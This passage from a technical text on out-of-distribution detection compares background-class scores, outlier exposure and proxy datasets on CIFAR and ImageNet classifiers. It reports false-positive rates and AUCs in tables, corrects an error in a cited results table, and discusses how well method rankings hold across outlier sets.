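| Faces | 76.00% | 0.45% | 1.04% | 6.26% |
| Average without OpenImages | 53.01% | 15.20% | 18.83% | 16.52% |

Proxies greatly reduced the average rate. On held-out OpenImages pictures, s₁ did best, as theory predicts. On CIFAR-100, s₁ accepted more outliers than s₂ and even more than an ordinary classifier trained without outliers. s₂ avoided most of this failure because its score includes the classifier's confidence.

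With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution, the average rates were 67.57% for ordinary confidence, 35.03% for outlier exposure, 31.14% for s₁ and 33.32% for s₂. The average leaves out faces because "man" and "woman" are CIFAR-100 classes. The reversal between s₁ and s₂ also appears in averages over five training runs. For CIFAR-10, s₁ averaged 19.2% and s₂ 16.0%, while for CIFAR-100 they averaged 31.1% and 35.5%, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 2.1 points.

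But the reversal depends on the choice of measure and test sets. s₂ had the better average AUC for both in-distributions (0.972 against 0.950 for CIFAR-10, and 0.905 against 0.884 for CIFAR-100). s₁ had the lower average FPR for CIFAR-100 only because of house numbers, where its FPR was 12% and that of s₂ was 37%. Without house numbers, the averages are 35.0% for s₁ and 32.6% for s₂. A benchmark average is itself an expected value over outlier models that weights each test set equally, so the choice of test sets partly determines which score does better.

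### Changing the proxies

Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the comparison with other proxies and another in-distribution. The average FPRs were:

| In-distribution | Proxies | Ordinary confidence | Outlier exposure | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | OpenImages | 53.0% | 15.2% | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | 67.6% | 35.0% | 31.1% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 64.6% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 7.4% |
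| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 82.3% | 34.9% | 34.8% | 35.9% |
| Nine groups of ImageNet animals | Other ImageNet classes | 36.7% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Average of the five settings | | 60.8% | 19.5% | 19.3% | 19.6% |

Proxies lowered the average across the five settings by about 41 points, and the three scores that used them differed by at most 0.3 points. Shared training of a classifier and a discriminator gave similar averages, with the discriminator alone and the combined scores between 18.4% and 18.9%.

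The Tiny Images results show that proxies help more when they resemble the outliers. Both CIFAR datasets are subsets of Tiny Images, though the proxies excluded their images. With proxies from OpenImages, s₁ accepted 72% of CIFAR-100 images as CIFAR-10, but with Tiny Images it accepted only 25%. For s₂ the rate fell from 55% to 24%, so the two scores became almost equal. The proxies probably account for most of this change, although the Tiny Images runs also used simpler image augmentation. Tiny Images is no longer a practical option, because its creators withdrew it after other researchers found offensive images in it.

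Even these proxies did not help much in the other direction, with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. All three scores accepted 79% to 82% of the outliers, about the same as ordinary confidence.

The ImageNet experiment used flowers, aircraft, cars and two kinds of noise as test outliers. Outlier exposure and both background-class scores accepted less than 0.5% of aircraft and cars but 21% to 23% of flowers. Flowers therefore account for nearly all of the average acceptance rate, and that low average is weak evidence of how the methods perform on other difficult outliers.

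Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that good proxies should be numerous, varied and mostly natural images. They also warn about accidental differences in processing. For example, if the proxies and in-distribution images were resized with different methods, a discriminator can reach 100% training accuracy by detecting traces of the resizing, without learning anything useful about new outliers.

To test a narrow outlier model, they used house numbers as the only proxies. Their table for this experiment repeats the ordinary classifier's results from the Tiny Images experiment under the wrong column headings, so its average covers the wrong test sets. With this corrected, the averages over sets other than house numbers are:

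| In-distribution | Measure | Ordinary confidence | Outlier exposure | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR at 95% TPR | 66.4% | 63.7% | 54.3% | 63.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUC | 0.852 | 0.884 | 0.836 | 0.896 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR at 95% TPR | 81.6% | 73.9% | 77.2% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUC | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.666 | 0.774 |

In both cases, the score s₁ was perfect on held-out house numbers but accepted all uniform noise. Most of the benefit of training on proxies disappeared, and the AUC of s₁ fell below that of a classifier trained without proxies.

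Bitterwolf and colleagues cite these runs to support including confidence when the proxies may be far from the real outliers. The AUCs agree with that advice, but for CIFAR-10 the background-class model had a lower FPR with s₁ than with s₂. The clearest support comes from the shared network, whose discriminator alone had an FPR of 73% and an AUC of 0.585 for CIFAR-10. Multiplying the discriminator's output by the classifier's confidence improved these to 46% and 0.902.

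### Do the rankings of scores stay the same?

The main benchmark contains enough results to check whether methods keep their order from one set of outliers to another. It includes eight combinations of score and training method that use proxies: trained energy, outlier exposure, three scores from a background-class network and three from a shared network. Ranking them by FPR on two sets of outliers gives these rank correlations:

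| Pair of outlier sets | CIFAR-10 as in-distribution | CIFAR-100 as in-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers and the other CIFAR dataset | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| The other CIFAR dataset and Tiny Images | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The ranking of the methods is fairly stable between two collections of similar small photographs, but it tends to reverse between photographs and house numbers. s₁ and the shared discriminator do best on house numbers and worst or nearly worst on the other CIFAR dataset. These correlations are rough because there are only eight methods and several share a network.

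*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors on 54 ImageNet classifiers, each trained differently, and eight sets of outliers. No detector is best in every case, and the results depend strongly on how the detector and the training method interact. As classifier accuracy rises, detection first improves, then declines once advanced training methods push accuracy above the baseline.

These differences must come at least partly from how closely each detector approximates the ideal score with a particular network's features and logits. The 54 classifiers have the same in-distribution, so the true class posterior, the true density, and the ideal score for any given set of outliers are the same for all of them.

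A better network can also help, even with the same score. When Li and colleagues tested confidence as the score, replacing the smallest network with the large pre-trained one lowered the average FPR by 26 points.
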